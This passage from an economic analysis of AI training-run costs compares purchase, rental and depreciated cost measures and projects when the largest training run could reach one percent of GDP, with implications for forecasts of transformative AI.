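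Spending on a single run could reach the ceiling within a few years of 2030, even if it is still far below it that year. If power demand kept growing after 2030 at the rates in *Scaling Intelligence*, a 16-gigawatt run would grow to 120 gigawatts in about two years, and a 4-gigawatt run in a little over four. The rent for one run would then reach one percent of GDP between 2032 and 2034, some ten years before Cotra expected. But a 120-gigawatt run would need more power than all the AI capacity that Epoch AI considers plausible for the whole world in 2030, so a shortage of power is more likely to slow the growth first.

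### What the choice of measure does to a forecast

Purchase cost in the 10-gigawatt example is 18 times the depreciated cost. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings, which would take about eight years if spending doubles every two years. The ceiling also rises with GDP in that time, so a forecaster who uses purchase cost will expect runs to reach it about nine years earlier than one who uses depreciation.

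The next table shows the year in which the largest run would reach one percent of GDP. It treats Cotra's $1 billion figure for 2025 as a rent and converts it to the other measures using the ratios from the 10-gigawatt example, so all three columns describe the same runs.

| Growth of spending | Purchase cost | Rental cost | Depreciated cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubles every two years | 2035 | 2042 | 2044 |
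| Doubles every year | 2030 | 2033 | 2034 |

The choice of measure matters less when spending grows faster. If spending doubles every year, the dates are only four years apart. If the projection started from $490 million, the estimated rent for Grok 4 in 2025, every date in that row would be about one year later, and every date for the slower growth would be about two years later.

The date when spending reaches the ceiling affects a forecast of advanced AI only if developers can't afford the necessary run before then. At 2025 prices, a developer spending one percent of GDP on purchases could carry out a 100-day run of about 6.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 650 times Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier models. If the one percent limit applied to rent instead, the run could be about 5.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If it applied to depreciation, the run could be about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

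A forecaster who thinks 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough for transformative AI can therefore ignore the choice of measure, because that run is well below the ceiling on all three. The choice matters if the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, because at 2025 prices that run is just affordable by depreciation but about 15 times too expensive by purchase cost. On Cotra's assumptions about GDP and the price of computation, the largest affordable run grows by about 36 percent a year. At that rate, the 10³⁰ FLOP run would become affordable in nearly nine years by purchase cost, but in less than two by rent, the measure that Cotra used. Better algorithms would shorten both waits.
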